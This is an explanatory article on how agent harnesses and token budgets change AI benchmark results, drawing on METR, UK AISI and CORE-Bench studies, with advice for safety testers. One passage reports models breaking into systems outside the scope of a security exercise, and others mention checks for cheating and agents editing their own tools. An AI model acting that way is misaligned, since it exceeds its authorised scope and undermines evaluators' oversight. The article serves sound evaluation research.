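Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code lowered Opus 4.1's score by 9 points and raised Opus 4.5's by 36. The benchmark has 45 tasks and each combination of model and harness ran once, so Opus 4.1's drop of four tasks could be chance, but Opus 4.5's gain of 16 is too large for that. The team suggests that the newer model may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hold back stronger models. After the team corrected grading errors, Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%.

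### When a weak harness hides an ability

A tester with only CORE-Agent would have concluded that Opus 4.5 could reproduce fewer than half of these papers. Such a mistake leads to a wrong ranking on a leaderboard, but it can do more harm in a safety test. A developer may release a model because it seems unable to do something dangerous, and someone with a better harness may then get the model to do it. Safety testers therefore put effort into elicitation.

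In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how much a better harness improves coding performance. On SWE-bench, it compared the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop with the strongest model in the best outside harness. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the outside harness gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

AISI's 40% increase is relative if read literally, but people often use the same words for percentage points, and AISI's wording doesn't rule that out. From a base score of 40%, a relative increase of 40% would give 56%, and an increase of 40 points would give 80%. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a comparison from the same period in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. That is an increase of 29 points, or 88% in relative terms, so it doesn't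 settle which meaning AISI intended.

The gap had narrowed in AISI's most recent tests, which covered models released up to October 2025. AISI could not determine whether harnesses had become less useful, scores were nearing the benchmark's maximum, or harness developers had not yet caught up with the newest models. The second explanation has since become stronger, because the best models now solve about 97% of SWE-bench Verified with only a shell.

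Starace's own results suggest that stronger models don't always depend less on the harness. Starace publicly registered a prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of harness, then tested five models on GAIA tasks in three harnesses. Instead, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, had the largest gap between harnesses, at 28 points on the harder tasks. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct harness also had different web tools from the other two, which may account for part of the difference.

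A harness can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary tests in which OpenAI measured how often its models broke into systems outside the scope of a security exercise. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran in a production harness rather than a research harness. Tests in the research harness would therefore overstate the product's risk, but testing only in the production harness would not show how the model behaves without that harness's restraints.

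### Token budgets

Too small a token budget can also hide an ability, as it did on AISI's cyber ranges. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models had up to 50 million tokens per attempt and a compaction tool. They solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

The success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the budget B doubled:

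success rate ≈ a + b · log₂ B

AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds an average of about 5.4 points. At that rate, another 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a token budget that was adequate for one generation may be too small for the next. Single runs were still affordable, averaging about $10 and always staying under $60, but running many tasks several times is expensive.

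The security company Irregular, which ran similar tests, proposes choosing a token budget by its cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is small because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what the work would cost, but a safety tester may need a larger one because a well-funded attacker might be willing to pay more.

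AISI tested only cyber tasks. It notes that results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, suggest that some software tasks may not benefit in the same way.

### METR's harnesses and checks

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. As of February 2026, METR mostly used two harnesses for this. One is a simple ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated proposal. In preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

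METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares each model's usual METR harness with its native harness. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million, and messages told the model how much of its budget it had used. The tester then checked the results in two ways:

- **Technical failures.** Where a native harness did much worse on a task, the tester read the transcripts. In some cases, the grader had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so the tester rescored those runs.
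- **Cheating.** A language model scanned every run for signs of cheating, and the tester reviewed the ones it flagged.

METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results to see whether the differences could be due to chance. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

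On CORE-Bench, by contrast, Claude Code had nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score. The tasks were different, and so were the harnesses that Claude Code was compared with. METR's plain loop may have suited the model better than CORE-Agent did. The native harnesses may also have been at a disadvantage because their developers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

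In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR also moved its tests to Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, and expanded its task set. New estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the uncertainty ranges of the old ones. But by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the strongest models had nearly exhausted even the larger set. For these models, a shortage of long tasks may limit the estimate more than the harness does.

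Starace notes that METR treats the figures in its time-horizon paper as reasonable lower bounds, since better elicitation could raise them. METR also uses other evidence to assess danger, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it considered the model's reasoning traces and OpenAI's statements about how well the tests had elicited the model's abilities. Such statements can fill gaps in an outside test, but they depend on the developer's honesty and on how hard it tried to elicit those abilities.

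### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues expressed the benefit of a harness in terms of training. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the harness. Let P(C) be the score of a model trained with compute C in a baseline harness, and P_H(C) its score in harness H. The gain is the number g for which

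P(g · C) = P_H(C)

According to Gundlach and colleagues, Davidson's team found gains of 10 to 100 for some techniques. One of these, a harness called LATS that searches through alternative sequences of actions, had a gain of about 10. Harnesses have become much more complex since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

Compute-equivalent gain makes improvements on different tests easier to compare, but it magnifies differences between models. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points, the 40 points that the full harness adds to model A in the invented table above are equivalent to a 100-fold increase in compute. The 16 points it adds to model B are equivalent to only about a 6-fold increase. Some benefits have no compute equivalent. For example, no amount of training lets a model read a sensor it isn't connected to.

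### Choosing a harness for a test

A tester can use one harness for every model, look for the best harness for each, or report results from several. In the invented table, these approaches lead to different answers:

| Approach | Question it answers | Answer for models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed harness | Which model does better under these conditions? | B by 14 points in the plain harness, or A by 10 in the full one |
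| Best available harness for each model | How much can each model do with good support? | A reaches 70% and B reaches 60% |
| Several harnesses | How much does the result depend on the harness? | A gains 40 points, B gains 16, and the ranking reverses |

A fixed harness, such as the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, is cheap, repeatable and easy to explain, but it may suit some models better than others. If the aim is to predict performance in practice, Gundlach and colleagues recommend fixing the harness that people will use.

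The best available harness suits safety tests, because someone who misuses a model can choose any harness. However, testers may not have found the best possible one. They also rarely put equal effort into every model. METR's time-horizon paper, for example, describes two to three weeks of engineering work on harnesses for two models and less for the rest. Testers should rerun the harness they choose on new tasks, as they should after an automated search.

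Only a test with several harnesses can reveal an interaction. Zhang and colleagues propose a minimum of two models in two meaningfully different harnesses, with the same tasks, limits and grading. This costs more, but testers could save money by using fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues measure the reliability of a model ranking on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT / T + V_MH / H + V_E / (T · H))

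V_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V_MT and V_MH measure how much those differences change with the task and the harness, and V_E is the remaining variation. T is the number of tasks and H the number of harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by T but leaves V_MH / H unchanged. On Online Mind2Web, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153, so a tester would have to add harnesses to improve it much.

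Hardy and colleagues estimate that testing models on 14 tasks from each of HAL's nine benchmarks would rank them across the whole set with a reliability of about 0.71. This would cost about $8,100, compared with over $47,000 for all the tasks, and the savings could pay for testing more harnesses.

### What a test report should include

Readers need to know which harness produced a score. The HAL team wants AI companies to disclose the harness with their results, and AISI wants testers to state their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings, including tools, context, checks on the output and permissions. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight parts and list permissions separately from the sandbox. They would also record changes to the harness during a run, since some agents can edit their own tools and settings.

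An invented record along these lines could look like this:

```
model:        Model A, version 2, high reasoning effort
harness:      ExampleAgent 1.4, no changes during runs
tools:        shell, file editor
context:      200,000 tokens, older messages summarized
permissions:  all commands allowed without approval
sandbox:      one container per task, no network
limits:       50 million tokens and 6 hours per attempt
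checks:       project tests run before submission
attempts:     3 per task, all counted
```

A reader who sees another score for model A with a limit of 2 million tokens would then know not to attribute the difference to a change in the model. The reader can't tell from the record how much the limit affected the score, because measuring that would take a second set of runs.

According to Gertler and colleagues, AI laws in the European Union, Colorado and South Korea require some relevant documentation, but none specifies a common way to document the harness. Full disclosure can also conflict with security. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a powerful harness may need protection from theft, much as a model's weights do. Safety testers could still publish the budget, the types of tools and the scores without releasing the harness's code.
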